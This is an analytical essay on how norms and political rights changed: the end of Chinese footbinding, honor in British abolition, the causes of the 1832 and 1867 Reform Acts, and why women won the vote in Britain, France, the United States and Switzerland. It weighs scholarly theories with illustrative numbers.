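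National shame also does not explain how an ordinary family could stop. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, treats footbinding as a convention, something each person does because everyone else does it, like driving on the left. Parents who hated the practice still had to find their daughter a husband, and most respectable families would not accept a bride with natural feet. Reformers therefore founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise provided husbands for the daughters whose feet were left unbound.

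Suppose a district has 100 families, and parents score a daughter's prospects out of 10. A girl with natural feet can marry only into families that have taken the pledge, so her score rises by 1 for every ten pledged families. A girl with bound feet scores 4 when everyone follows the custom, after her parents allow for her pain and injuries. Mackie assumes that bound feet become a bigger advantage as they become rarer, so her score rises slightly as other families give up the custom. The last column shows the score for bound feet after a campaign has convinced parents that binding does more harm than they had thought.

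| Families in the pledge | Natural feet | Bound feet | Bound feet, after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

A family that gives up footbinding alone drops from a score of 4 to 0. If 40 families pledge together, each still scores 4, and every new recruit helps them all. But any of the 40 could get 4.8 by breaking its pledge. Pledging in public helped because breaking the promise would damage the family's honor. Once more than 50 families have joined, everyone else has a reason to follow. The campaign lowers that tipping point to 25, so a society with 40 members can bring over the whole district.

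The speed of the change supports Mackie's account. Missionaries founded the first anti-footbinding society in 1874, and a Chinese one based in Shanghai eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, footbinding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls of the usual age for binding, since many older women would still have had bound feet.

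The anthropologist Hill Gates, whose work Mackie discusses, offers an economic explanation for footbinding and its decline. The practice was more common where women did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and it declined as cheap factory goods replaced what they made. The people Gates surveyed almost never reported receiving direct propaganda against footbinding. Mackie replies that the societies could have influenced the countryside indirectly, through the example of the elite. That is plausible, but the societies had only 300,000 members in a country of some 400 million people, so they explain the change in the cities better than in the villages.

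Africa provides better evidence that collective promises can end such a custom. Mackie recommended them in 1996 as a way to stop female genital cutting. Two years later he learned that villagers in Senegal had invented the same method without knowing of his theory, and that it had worked in Malicounda.

### National honor and the slave trade

Slavery was harder to influence through honor. Slave owners made money from slavery whatever their neighbors did, and the people they enslaved were outside the group whose respect Britons wanted.

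Appiah argues that honor mattered anyway. Like Brown, he points to the quarrel over American independence, which made slavery a matter of national reputation. The campaigner Granville Sharp called slavery and the slave trade a source of "indelible disgrace" to the nation. Davis accepts that national honor was important, and adds that Napoleon's restoration of slavery helped Britain gain honor by abolishing the slave trade while at war with France.

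Appiah also thinks that British workers turned against slavery to defend their own honor. Slavery associated manual labor with a despised group, which insulted anyone who was proud of working for a living. In *The Life of Honor* he applies this to the mid-nineteenth century and says that working-class opinion helped keep Britain from supporting the South in the American Civil War. Britain had freed its own slaves almost thirty years before that war. Davis finds the same feeling among workers in the later stages of Britain's own campaign against slavery, when people of all classes signed petitions.

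But pride in labor could also turn workers against the abolitionists. *Slavery and the Birth of Working-Class Racism in England, 1814–1833* (Hanley 2016) examines radical writers such as William Cobbett and Richard Carlile, who told English workers that they deserved help and political rights more than Black slaves did. By the early 1830s, some radicals were defending slavery outright. Hanley stresses that workers had no single view of slavery and that these writers did not represent them all. Still, these writers appealed to much the same pride that Appiah describes and reached the opposite conclusion, so this pride alone cannot explain why workers signed antislavery petitions.

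### What "we" British stand for

Agnes Tam gives a more detailed account of how honor entered the British campaign. She begins by criticizing Anderson's view that pressure from the oppressed corrects the bias of the powerful. Tam agrees that this can happen but thinks most Britons didn't have that bias. Defenders of the slave trade mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about Britain's economic interests. Tam concludes that the public already thought the trade was wrong and that something other than bias kept them passive.

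Tam thinks it was loyalty to shared expectations. Tam borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that members of a group can jointly commit themselves to a rule and then owe it to one another to follow it. People wear black to a funeral because that is what "we" do, though morality does not require it. Such expectations can override both conscience and self-interest. Under segregation in the American South, some restaurants and hotels turned away Black customers whose money they wanted, because other white people would have thought it disloyal to serve them. Some of these businesses later lobbied for the 1964 law that banned this discrimination.

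According to Tam, Britons before the 1770s took pride in their country's prosperity and secure private property, and the slave trade seemed to serve both. Critics could therefore show that the trade was cruel without showing that it was un-British. To change a shared expectation, people need what Tam calls "We"-reasons, which members of a group give one another about what the group stands for. The early Quaker critics appealed to their own religion and spoke mainly to other Quakers, so they gave the rest of the country no such reasons.

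The campaigners of 1787 addressed people as Britons. Both sides agreed that Britain stood for freedom, but defenders of the slave trade meant the freedom to trade and use one's property, while abolitionists meant freedom from another person's arbitrary power. Abolitionists could cite a 1772 ruling by the judge Lord Mansfield in favor of a runaway slave whose owner wanted to ship him out of England. The ruling's exact legal meaning is disputed, but the public took it to mean that slavery was contrary to English law. Abolitionists also called the planters "colonials," as if they were foreigners. Tam thinks patriotism was the fundamental motive of most people who joined the movement.

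Enslaved people did not take part in this conversation as equals. Most founders, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano also campaigned, but they were a small minority. Cugoano wrote as an African and wanted to abolish slavery itself, which was more than the movement asked for. Tam therefore denies that this was the equal contest between powerful and powerless that Anderson's theory requires.

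Tam concedes that slave resistance helped teach white people, including Mansfield, that slaves were persons, and that without the moral case against slavery, Britons might have had no reason to reconsider their honor. Tam also concedes that "we"-reasoning fails if everyone in the group is ignorant or afraid to speak, because outsiders have no standing to challenge what the group expects of its members.

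Tam is right about who took part in the British campaign before 1807. The argument works less well for 1833, when a slave revolt in Jamaica had just helped force the government to act. It is also doubtful that most Britons already knew slavery was wrong. Tam quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer of the time, to show how widely the nation had accepted slavery, but Bisset says that even opponents of arbitrary power had never questioned whether slavery was just. If so, many people needed to be persuaded as well as roused to act. Davis makes a similar criticism of Appiah. Antislavery arguments reached large numbers of people only in the late eighteenth century, along with religious changes and a new sensitivity to cruelty.

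### A separate cause or a means?

Other reviewers also think that Appiah gives honor too much credit. In a 2013 review of *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Dan Demetriou points out that someone could write a similar book about religion, which has also delayed moral change until people reshaped their beliefs. In *Analysing honour*, Harvey (2011) gives a Marxist explanation based on the rise of new classes, and complains that Appiah leaves out the Caribbean slave revolts and names none of the Chinese women who campaigned against footbinding.

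The political theorist Sharon Krause, in *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah* (2011), thinks the footbinding and slave trade cases mostly show a concern for reputation. Honor also includes the self-respect that comes from living up to one's principles. The difference matters because a country that cared only about its reputation could hide what it was doing.

Shame can also fail or backfire. Appiah told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that it works only on people who agree, at least in some sense, that they are doing wrong. When Scottish missionaries campaigned against female genital cutting in Kenya in the 1930s, they revived a custom that had been dying out. The American South is a more serious problem for Appiah's theory. Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist and former slave, campaigned in Britain because he thought a lack of foreign condemnation helped slavery survive in the United States. But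 white Southerners had a strong honor culture of their own, which Davis says Appiah never mentions. They defended slavery more openly as criticism grew, and it took a war to free their slaves.

Honor therefore looks more like a way other causes took effect than a separate cause. Codes of honor can last for centuries, so something else has to explain why they change. Dueling lost prestige as the aristocracy lost power, and footbinding did so after military defeats and contact with foreigners. In Britain, abolitionists did much to change ideas of national honor by arguing about what the country stood for.

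Appiah accepts much of this. In the bookstore talk, he said that changing a norm takes a social movement whose members commit together, and that people also need an honorable alternative to the old practice. If Tam is right, the movement needs members whom the dominant group regards as its own, which puts excluded people at a disadvantage however good their arguments are.

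## Was the vote for working men won or granted?

In 1830 at most 3 percent of English people could vote. Only Parliament could change the voting rules, and most of its members were landowners, businessmen, lawyers and army officers who had done well under those rules. Many members expected poorer voters to raise their taxes. Lord Elcho, a Liberal who opposed reform in the 1860s, said democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich." Parliament still extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

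The Reform Act of 1832 mainly helped the middle class. It gave the vote to townsmen with property worth at least £10 a year and to country tenants who paid £50 in rent. It also moved seats from small boroughs to the counties as well as the industrial towns. Afterward, perhaps 4 to 6 percent of English people could vote. The act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in the towns and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

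### Why the rich could not just promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites shared power because they feared revolution. A government facing unrest can repress it, buy it off or extend the vote. Their model compares only the last two.

In the model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor can seize the country's wealth, but doing so would destroy part of it. In most years they are too disorganized to try. When the poor do become dangerous, the rich can calm them by taxing themselves and handing over the money. But the poor know that the rich will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes.

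To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a revolt is worth 30 a year to workers, after allowing for the damage, and a transfer from the rich is worth 40. The rich promise to pay the 40 every year, but they will pay only when workers threaten them, which happens one year in five. The transfer then averages 8 a year, less than workers would gain by revolting, so the promise doesn't stop them from revolting. With the vote, workers can set taxes and receive 40 every year, so they have no reason to revolt.

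This average slightly understates the offer, because workers are sure of the first payment. Suppose they value each year's income 5 percent less than the previous year's. The promise is then worth

40 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 9.6 a year

where 0.8 is the chance that workers pose no threat in a given later year. That is still far below 30.

Surprisingly, the model implies that if workers could threaten revolt four years in five, transfers would average 32 and the rich could keep the peace without giving up any power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, got social insurance before democracy. The political scientist Przeworski objects in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) that Germany gave most men the vote when it unified, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that the vote gave these men little power. That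 argument has some merit, since the German parliament could not appoint ministers, but Germany supports the model less strongly than it first appears to.

The model also fits the act of 1832 badly. Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending the vote to a few more people has no value as a promise if the poor remain outnumbered at the polls, and the 1832 act left them outnumbered. Yet ministers were clearly afraid. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the bill, opposed votes for all men and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

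### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

Grey's party, the Whigs, took office in November 1830 after decades of mostly Tory government. In March 1831 the Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey then called an election that was close to a referendum on reform, and the Whigs won comfortably. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. Grey resigned in May 1832, and riots followed in the industrial towns. The king then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tory lords gave way.

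*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) studies the election. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm laborers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and demanded money from farmers and clergymen. They signed many of their threatening letters with the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing." The rioters were mostly angry about low wages and unemployment. They could not vote, and the reform bill would not give them the vote.

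Aidt and Franck think the riots made revolution seem possible to voters and to the patrons who controlled many seats. Both groups feared that radical politicians would join forces with the laborers. A limited reform could satisfy the middle-class dissidents who might otherwise lead a revolution. This would explain how the act could reduce the threat from the poor without giving them anything.

To test the idea, Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. The average was 9.5. They then checked whether the Whigs and their Radical allies did better where there had been more riots. Across England, the Whigs and Radicals' combined share of seats rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

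Riots might have been more common in places that were already turning Whig, so Aidt and Franck also used walking time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, as an instrumental variable. The riots began there and spread along the roads as laborers heard what others had done, so walking time helps predict how many riots a place had. It should have had no other connection with the election.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on the Whig share | Implied part of the 13.7-point gain |
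|---|---|---|
| All constituencies, allowing for past politics, patronage and the local economy | 0.47 points per riot | About 5 points |
| Places with two or more riots, matched with similar places that had one or none | About 14 points | 10 or 11 points |
| Only the differences in rioting that walking time from Sevenoaks predicts | 2.5 points per riot | About 24 points |

All three estimates agree in direction, and other checks support them. The riots did not predict how a constituency had voted in 1830, before most of the riots happened. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect in 1831, which suggests people reacted to violence they had seen or heard about locally.

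The size of the effect is much less certain. The largest estimate implies that the Whigs would have lost ground in England without the riots, which is hard to believe because they were campaigning on a popular bill. That estimate also relies on walking time from Sevenoaks, which is related to much else about a place's location. When Aidt and Franck controlled for latitude and longitude, walking time no longer predicted the riots well. They describe the smallest estimate, 5 points, as about half of the Whig gain, but it is little more than a third of the 13.7-point gain. On that estimate, the Whigs would still have won just over half the English seats without the riots, so the claim that they owed their majority to the riots depends on the larger estimates.

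MPs seem to have reacted differently from voters. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines the Commons vote of March 1831, held after the worst of the riots. Rural violence did not influence how MPs voted, but urban violence had some influence. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Some MPs also had a more practical motive, because their counties stood to gain seats.

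The election was only one of several points at which reform could have failed. The riots also do not explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. They had already supported it for years, partly from principle and partly because they expected men of property to vote for them. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would still have reformed itself without the threat of revolution, though not in 1832.

### Revolutions abroad

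Evidence from one election cannot show whether threats mattered elsewhere. Comparisons between countries must account for confounders, such as a recession that leads workers to protest and also turns voters against the government.

In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) get around this by counting revolutions in other countries. Danish politics did not cause the French revolution of 1848, but news of it reached Copenhagen, and the Danish king soon accepted a constitution and a wider franchise. The Netherlands, like Denmark, had no revolution that year but also reformed. Aidt and Jensen follow 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938, and in some tests give more weight to revolutions nearby or in countries with related languages.

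Aidt and Jensen estimate that one extra revolutionary event in Europe raised the share of potential voters who had the vote by just under 2 percentage points in the short run, and by about 33 points in the long run if the higher level of threat continued. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, one extra event roughly doubled the chance of a major reform that year, from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. They found little support for the idea that rising incomes, schooling and city life produced democracy, which counts against a simple economic explanation. They found some evidence that war encouraged reform.

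This method has a weakness, because news of a revolution can inspire people as well as frighten them. A Danish liberal who read about Paris in 1848 might have become more hopeful, and a Danish official might have decided that the old system was unjust. Both effects would probably be stronger near the revolution, so giving more weight to nearby events does not separate these effects from that of fear. The published version of *Workers of the world, unite!* more cautiously describes the evidence as "consistent with" the threat explanation.

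Przeworski uses a much broader dataset, covering voting rules around the world since representative institutions began. The results, along with politicians' statements, strongly support the view that poorer men won the vote by threatening revolution. Women, by contrast, seem to have gained it mainly because parties were competing for votes.

Przeworski measures the threat by strikes, riots, demonstrations and other unrest inside each country, so confounders are again a problem. Aidt and Jensen add that most of these records begin after the First World War, when many European countries had already given all men the vote. But the two studies have different weaknesses and reach similar conclusions, which makes the threat explanation more credible than either study could alone. Neither covers the United States. Przeworski left it out because the states set their own voting rules, and Acemoglu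 and Robinson concede that the American evidence for their theory is mixed.

### Elites with reasons of their own

Some members of the elite may have wanted more voters. The economists Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that a small electorate encouraged politicians to buy support with jobs and favors instead of providing the clean water and paved streets that many voters would have preferred.

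A hypothetical borough has 100 voters and £1,000 of public money. A politician needs to win over only the 20 who are undecided, so he promises them £50 each and the other 80 nothing. The same money could pay for a water supply worth £8 to every voter, but the undecided voters prefer £50. If 900 more people get the vote, and 200 of the 1,000 voters are undecided, the money comes to only £5 for each undecided voter, so promising the water supply wins more votes. The 80 original voters who got nothing before now gain £8 each. Most of the original voters therefore benefit from sharing the vote, even if nobody threatens them.

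British towns badly needed this kind of spending. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed both rich and poor. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and better roads. Meanwhile, spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. If the rich extended the vote as a promise to share their wealth, they took a long time to share it.

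Acemoglu and Robinson can point to the rise in taxes from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and in the share of ten-year-olds in school from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. But Przeworski warns against treating whatever came after a reform as its result, and the warning applies to both theories. Britain had also fought a world war by 1927, which may explain some of the rise in taxes. Similarly, better drains after reform do not show that MPs voted for reform in order to get them. Lizzeri and Persico argue that reform could have made sense to much of the elite even without the threat of revolution, though they do not deny that the threat helped.

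The act of 1867 is the best British case for another elite explanation, competition between parties. In 1866 the Liberal government proposed a modest extension of the vote. Conservatives and rebel Liberals defeated it, and the government fell. The Conservatives took office with about 290 MPs against 360. Benjamin Disraeli, their leader in the Commons, first offered a weaker bill, saw that it would fail, and then accepted one more radical than the Liberal bill he had helped defeat.

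Some historians conclude that Disraeli was trying to win the new voters' gratitude. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act was a strange way to win elections. It increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives lost the election of 1868. Politicians can miscalculate, so the defeat does not show what Disraeli intended. A better explanation may be that both parties thought reform was coming and wanted to write it themselves. Disraeli limited how many seats moved from the counties to the boroughs.

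Party competition also does not easily explain the timing. The parties had been rivals throughout the 1850s, when Lord John Russell repeatedly proposed giving the vote to better-off workers and the Commons showed little interest. From 1859 to 1865 the Liberal prime minister and the Conservative leader cooperated to keep the subject out of Parliament. The difference by 1867 was pressure from outside Parliament. A recession had caused hardship, and campaigners had founded two national reform organizations. In July 1866 one of them, the Reform League, called a meeting in London's Hyde Park that turned into a major clash with the police.

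But pressure did not always work. In the 1830s and 1840s the Chartists built one of the largest working-class movements of the century to demand votes for all men. Their last great demonstration, in April 1848, failed, and Parliament gave them nothing. Lizzeri and Persico cite this failure as a reason to doubt that Britain was ever close to revolution. Like the antislavery petitions of 1792, it shows that a large movement could lose when the men in power were united. In 1867 those men were competing to settle the question, and pressure from below and party rivalry together explain the act better than either does alone.

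The political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice by rulers, whether to prevent revolution, provide public goods or outbid rivals, may help explain up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. The Duke of Wellington arguably made such a mistake in November 1830, when as prime minister he told the Lords that the electoral system needed no reform. His government fell within weeks, and Grey replaced him.

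Mistakes of this kind are a bigger problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which elites calculate correctly, than for the contest explanation. A ruler's mistake usually leads to democracy only if someone is ready to take advantage of it, and in 1830 the Whigs and a large reform movement were ready. But if Treisman is right, luck affected the timing more than the other theories allow.

### Fear is not persuasion

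Working men mostly won the vote. Pressure from outside Parliament best explains why reform came when it did, while elites had more say over its terms. Riots and mass meetings are forms of contest, so their role supports the claim that contest caused the change. It gives much weaker support to Anderson's view that contest improves moral judgment. A landowner who votes for reform because a mob has burned his neighbor's barn may not have changed his moral views, and the same is true of the Southern store owners who desegregated to protect their sales.

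The Swing riots are an extreme example. The rioters wanted better wages, and few of them seem to have said anything about elections, so they could not have persuaded voters that the franchise was unjust. If Aidt and Franck are right, the riots helped other people get the vote by making property owners afraid.

Acemoglu and Robinson go further and doubt that changing values did much to get working men the vote anywhere. Rousseau and Thomas Paine had readers across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democratic much later than Britain and France. As with slavery, the delay shows that ideas were not enough, but they could still have been necessary. The reform movement needed a demand that people could unite around, and the Whig leaders had some principled reasons for supporting reform before the riots started.

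There is also some evidence of persuasion. The March 1831 vote suggests that peaceful agitation influenced MPs more than rural violence did, although peaceful crowds can frighten people too. *Redefining the Nation* argues that ideas about who belonged to the political community shaped changes in the franchise, and discusses the historian Keith McClelland's view that the new figure of the "respectable and independent" man was crucial. Reformers who used this language made a moral argument to MPs that some workers had earned the vote, but it left out the poorest men and all women.

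What happened after a reform may reveal more than the vote itself. In France, the revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote, but in 1850, once the immediate danger had passed, conservatives took it away from 2.8 million of them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites cannot take the franchise back in this way. Britain never reversed its reform acts, and fear of revolution cannot easily explain that, because the fear came and went. Both parties may have soon come to depend on the new voters. People who had opposed reform may also have come to think it was right, but the studies of riots and votes were not designed to detect such a change of mind.

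## Why did women get the vote when they did?

Men had little reason to fear a revolution by women. The economists Braun and Kvasnicka (2010) even say, in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, that women nowhere won the vote by force or the threat of it. That overlooks the British suffragettes, who set fire to empty houses but never came close to toppling a government. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that the threat of revolution did not matter when Britain let women vote in 1918, and Przeworski's data point to competition between parties instead. Since fear explains so little here, women's suffrage is a better place than the reform acts to look for evidence that persuasion mattered.

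### What politicians expected to gain

According to the political scientist Dawn Langan Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020), some men already had the vote when women got it in about 44 percent of the countries that have granted women's suffrage. Colonial rulers or occupying powers imposed women's suffrage in another 28 percent. In 15 percent, men and women first got the vote together, and the rest had mixed histories, often with a dictatorship in between. Teele's theory covers the first group, which includes Britain, France and the United States.

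In this theory, a party has a reason to look for new voters only if it might lose the next election. It also needs some idea of how women would vote, which a broad suffrage movement can supply, along with an organization that could get women to the polls. Teele thinks reform came when competition and a strong movement coincided, which would explain why some legislatures refused women the vote one year and granted it the next. In Quebec in 1939, for example, the Liberals hoped to win with women's votes.

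Teele also looked at who was in power when 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia gave women the vote. The leaders were divided almost evenly among left, center and right. Conservatives in Chile had a motive because they expected Catholic women to support them. The split counts against the idea that progressives gave women the vote over conservative opposition. But it would also fit a change of opinion that reached every party, so it doesn't show that politicians acted mainly to win votes.

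France supports Teele's argument better. In May 1919 the Chamber of Deputies passed a bill to give women the vote. Many members of the Radical Party, a centrist party hostile to the Catholic Church, opposed it, as did nearly all of Georges Clemenceau's cabinet. The title of Teele's chapter on the Radicals' opposition, *The “Clerical Peril”*, refers to the prospect of women voting as their priests wished. The same religious division weakened the suffrage movement, because some women who believed in equality worried that Catholic women would use the vote against the republic.

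The French Senate then stalled the bill. *René Héry, portrait d'un antisuffragiste* (2022) describes a special committee that rarely met and a 1919 report that senators did not debate until November 1922, when they rejected the bill 156 to 134. Many politicians and journalists had expected the Senate to bury it, so a deputy could vote yes in 1919 without expecting to face women at the polls. French women gained the vote only in 1944, when Charles de Gaulle's wartime administration in Algiers, which had no Senate to obstruct it, granted it by decree.

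### Allies and arithmetic in the American states

Wyoming Territory let women vote in 1869. By 1914 eleven other states had followed, and ten of the twelve were in the West. Teele's American chapter, *Remember the Ladies*, attributes the pattern to the same two conditions, a broad nonpartisan movement and competitive state legislatures.

The political scientist Corrine McConnaughy, writing in Good Authority, doubts that American suffragists could offer politicians women's votes. The campaigner Susan B. Anthony told the Senate in 1884 that women had their own party loyalties and would not vote as a unit. Suffragists also had reason to avoid looking partisan, since changing a constitution usually required votes from both main parties. In McConnaughy's account, they succeeded by allying with men who already had the vote, especially in farmers' organizations, labor unions and small parties.

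In 1893, Colorado became the first state to approve women's suffrage in a referendum. The new Populist Party, built by farmers' and labor groups, campaigned for it, and at least a dozen women were delegates at the party's convention. McConnaughy estimates that a county's support for suffrage was 7 percentage points higher for every 10 points the Populists had won there the year before. The Populist governor lost the 1894 election, when women voted for the first time.

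McConnaughy also examined the Senate's final votes on the Nineteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying women the vote. Support for the Progressive Party in a senator's state in 1912 was one of the best predictors of his vote. Neither his own party nor whether women in his state could already vote helped explain it. This fits poorly with Teele's explanation, because senators who already had women among their voters should have been the most eager to please them. McConnaughy's explanation fits the United States better, while Teele's works best where religion or class made women's votes look predictable.

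Some men campaigned directly for women's suffrage. *Who Won Women's Suffrage* uses the records of the New York Men's League for Woman Suffrage to argue that the league's members made women's suffrage acceptable to other men. Tam's account of honor would predict this, since the members were men, the group whose expectations had to change.

The sociologist Holly McCammon and colleagues looked for what successful state campaigns had in common. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, a chapter of McConnaughy's book, they found that conflict between parties made politicians more vulnerable to the movement's demands, and that women's changing economic and political position made the idea of a woman voter less controversial. Teele cites the study as one of those linking large movements and public tactics, such as rallies and marches, with early success.

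The number of suffragists does not explain why western states gave women the vote first. Suffragists formed an association in every state except Wyoming, according to McCammon (2001), yet women got the vote there first. Braun and Kvasnicka cite research showing that membership was about as high in the South, where the movement had the least success, as in the West, where it had the most.

Braun and Kvasnicka think the American West gave women the vote first because it had so few women. In 1870 it had 330 men for every 100 women aged 15 to 49, compared with 95 in the Northeast. Men there gave up less influence by letting women vote. To test this explanation, Braun and Kvasnicka estimated the chance that a state without women's suffrage would adopt it in a given year between 1866 and 1919. The chance was higher in states with more men per woman, even after they allowed for differences in population,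 wealth, work and region.

Their results on work and education agree with those of McCammon and colleagues. In the fullest analysis, each additional percentage point of girls in school raised the yearly chance of adoption by about 13 percent, and each additional point of women in paid work raised it by about 27 percent, though the second estimate is less certain. A larger manufacturing workforce lowered the chance, perhaps because employers expected women to vote for stricter labor laws.

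The size of the sex-ratio effect depends heavily on the method. In 1910 the West had 38 more men per 100 women than the Midwest. The fullest analysis implies that this difference multiplied the yearly chance of adoption by

e^(0.038 × 38) ≈ 4.2

but the simplest analysis, with a coefficient of 0.006, gives only 1.3. The fullest version uses 18 characteristics of each state, plus adjustments for the period, to explain 29 adoptions. With so few adoptions, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Individual states are mixed evidence too. New Mexico, where the sexes were nearly balanced, was the last western state to let women vote, but Utah was even more balanced and acted second. Braun and Kvasnicka attribute Utah's early start to its Mormon leaders, who wanted to show that polygamy did not degrade women.

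### Property rights are a different outcome

Some economists argue that men gave women rights because doing so benefited men. Their best-developed theory is about married women's right to own property and control their earnings, not the vote. A wife could have either right without the other. For example, she could vote and still need her husband's permission to take a job.

In *Women's Liberation*, Doepke and Tertilt (2009) start from a conflict in each man's interests. He would prefer his own wife to have no rights, but he wants his daughters to be able to stand up to their husbands. He also wants his children to marry well-educated people, and in the model, mothers with more power at home secure more schooling for their children. Because a law giving women rights would also apply to his wife, he has to weigh these interests against one another.

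Suppose a man loses 5 from a property law because it reduces his power over his wife, and gains 2 through his daughters. He also benefits because the law improves the education of other families' children. When schooling does little to raise earnings, that benefit is worth 1 to him, so his gains total 3 and he opposes the law. If new kinds of work make schooling more valuable and the benefit rises to 4, his gains total 6 and he supports it. Doepke, Tertilt and Voena (2012) conclude more broadly that technological change gave men more to lose from patriarchy.

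The timing gives the theory some support. Doepke and Tertilt point out that married women gained many legal rights long before they could vote, so male legislators were not trying to please women voters. But these men may still have acted under pressure, since Teele notes that many of the women who campaigned for the vote also campaigned for property rights.

Evidence about women's property rights cannot stand in for evidence about their right to vote, because the two did not advance together. In the United States the East led on property rights, while the vote came first in the West. Switzerland reversed the usual order, in which property rights came before the vote. Swiss women could vote nationally from 1971, but husbands remained the legal heads of their households until a new marriage law took effect in 1988.

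### British militancy and the First World War

Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union, the main suffragette organization, in 1903. Its members interrupted meetings, smashed windows and later turned to arson. Many went on hunger strike in prison. Millicent Fawcett led a much larger organization that used only lawful methods.

Militancy does not seem to have won votes in Parliament before the First World War. In May 1911 the Commons backed a bill to give some women the vote by 255 to 88. In March 1912, weeks after suffragettes had smashed windows across central London, MPs rejected a similar bill by 222 to 208. The window-smashing was only part of the reason. Many Irish MPs changed sides because they feared that a dispute over suffrage would endanger self-government for Ireland. Still, the defeat is hard to reconcile with the idea that MPs were yielding to militant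 pressure.

Teele gives more credit to the lawful campaigners. The governing Liberals thought reform would hurt them, partly because women with property might vote Conservative. From 1912 a group of Liberal suffragists therefore turned to the Labour Party. According to Teele (2014), *Ordinary Democratization*, they gave Labour money and other resources in exchange for a promise to push for women's suffrage. The pact, called the Election Fighting Fund, gave Liberals a reason to worry about losing seats to Labour. Teele (2015), in *Militancy shines on the big screen*, calls the alliance central to women's inclusion in the 1918 act.

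The pact had not produced a suffrage law by the time war broke out in 1914 and the militants suspended their campaign. In June 1917 the Commons approved votes for women by 385 to 55. This was the same Parliament that had rejected the bill in 1912. The war had postponed the general election, so its members had changed their positions without facing the voters again.

Women's war work probably doesn't fully explain why they got the vote, though it is a common explanation. The act excluded women under 30, and many munitions workers were in their twenties. Gratitude may have given former opponents an honorable reason to change sides, even if it didn't cause the reform.

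The war mattered more clearly in other ways. Soldiers and war workers had moved away from home and lost their place on the electoral register, so Parliament had to rewrite the voting rules anyway. All the main parties governed in coalition, which made it harder for any one of them to block reform for its own advantage. The age limit kept women to about 40 percent of voters, which dealt with the worry about the number of women voters that Braun and Kvasnicka describe.

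Militancy may have helped indirectly. Teele suggests that the militants made moderates look respectable and gave them better access to newspapers and politicians. Ministers also did not want the arson to resume after the war. Both effects are plausible, but there is no comparison within British history that would separate them from the influence of the lawful campaign. Women were included in the 1918 law because of decades of campaigning, though the war probably explains its timing.

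The idea that war brought women the vote has weaker support in other countries. Austria, Germany and Poland enfranchised women in 1918, as their old governments collapsed. But the Netherlands did so in 1919 and Sweden in 1921, though both had been neutral. France lost over a million men and still refused women the vote. The economist Daniel Hicks, whom Teele cites, finds that the statistical link between war and women's suffrage comes mainly from European countries and the Second World War.

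### Copying other countries

News of reform abroad also spread. *Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) studied 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that, as the century went on, conditions inside a country mattered less and international links mattered more. Letting women vote had become expected of a modern state. According to Teele, every new constitution since 1950 that let men vote has included women on the same terms.

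Women in countries that adopted suffrage late could therefore gain the vote without a large local campaign, as in Teele's example of Turkey. But campaigners had already succeeded elsewhere, as they had before Dutch abolition.

### When men had to vote on it

Switzerland gave men a lasting right to vote in 1848 and was one of the last countries in Europe to include women. A change to its constitution needs the approval of most voters and most cantons, the regions that make up the country. Women therefore had to win over the men who already voted. American suffragists often faced the same obstacle:

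| Place and date | The proposal | What male voters did |
|---|---|---|
| American states, 1870–1910 | 17 referendums on women's suffrage | Approved two |
| New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, 1915 | A referendum in each state | Rejected all four; New York reversed its decision in 1917 |
| Ohio, 1917 | A law letting women vote for president, passed by the legislature | Repealed it within months |
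| Switzerland, 1959 | A national vote for women, approved by parliament | Rejected it by 67 percent to 33 |
| Switzerland, 1971 | The same reform | Approved it by 66 percent to 34 |
| Appenzell Innerrhoden, 1990 | A vote for women in the canton's own affairs | Rejected it for the third time |

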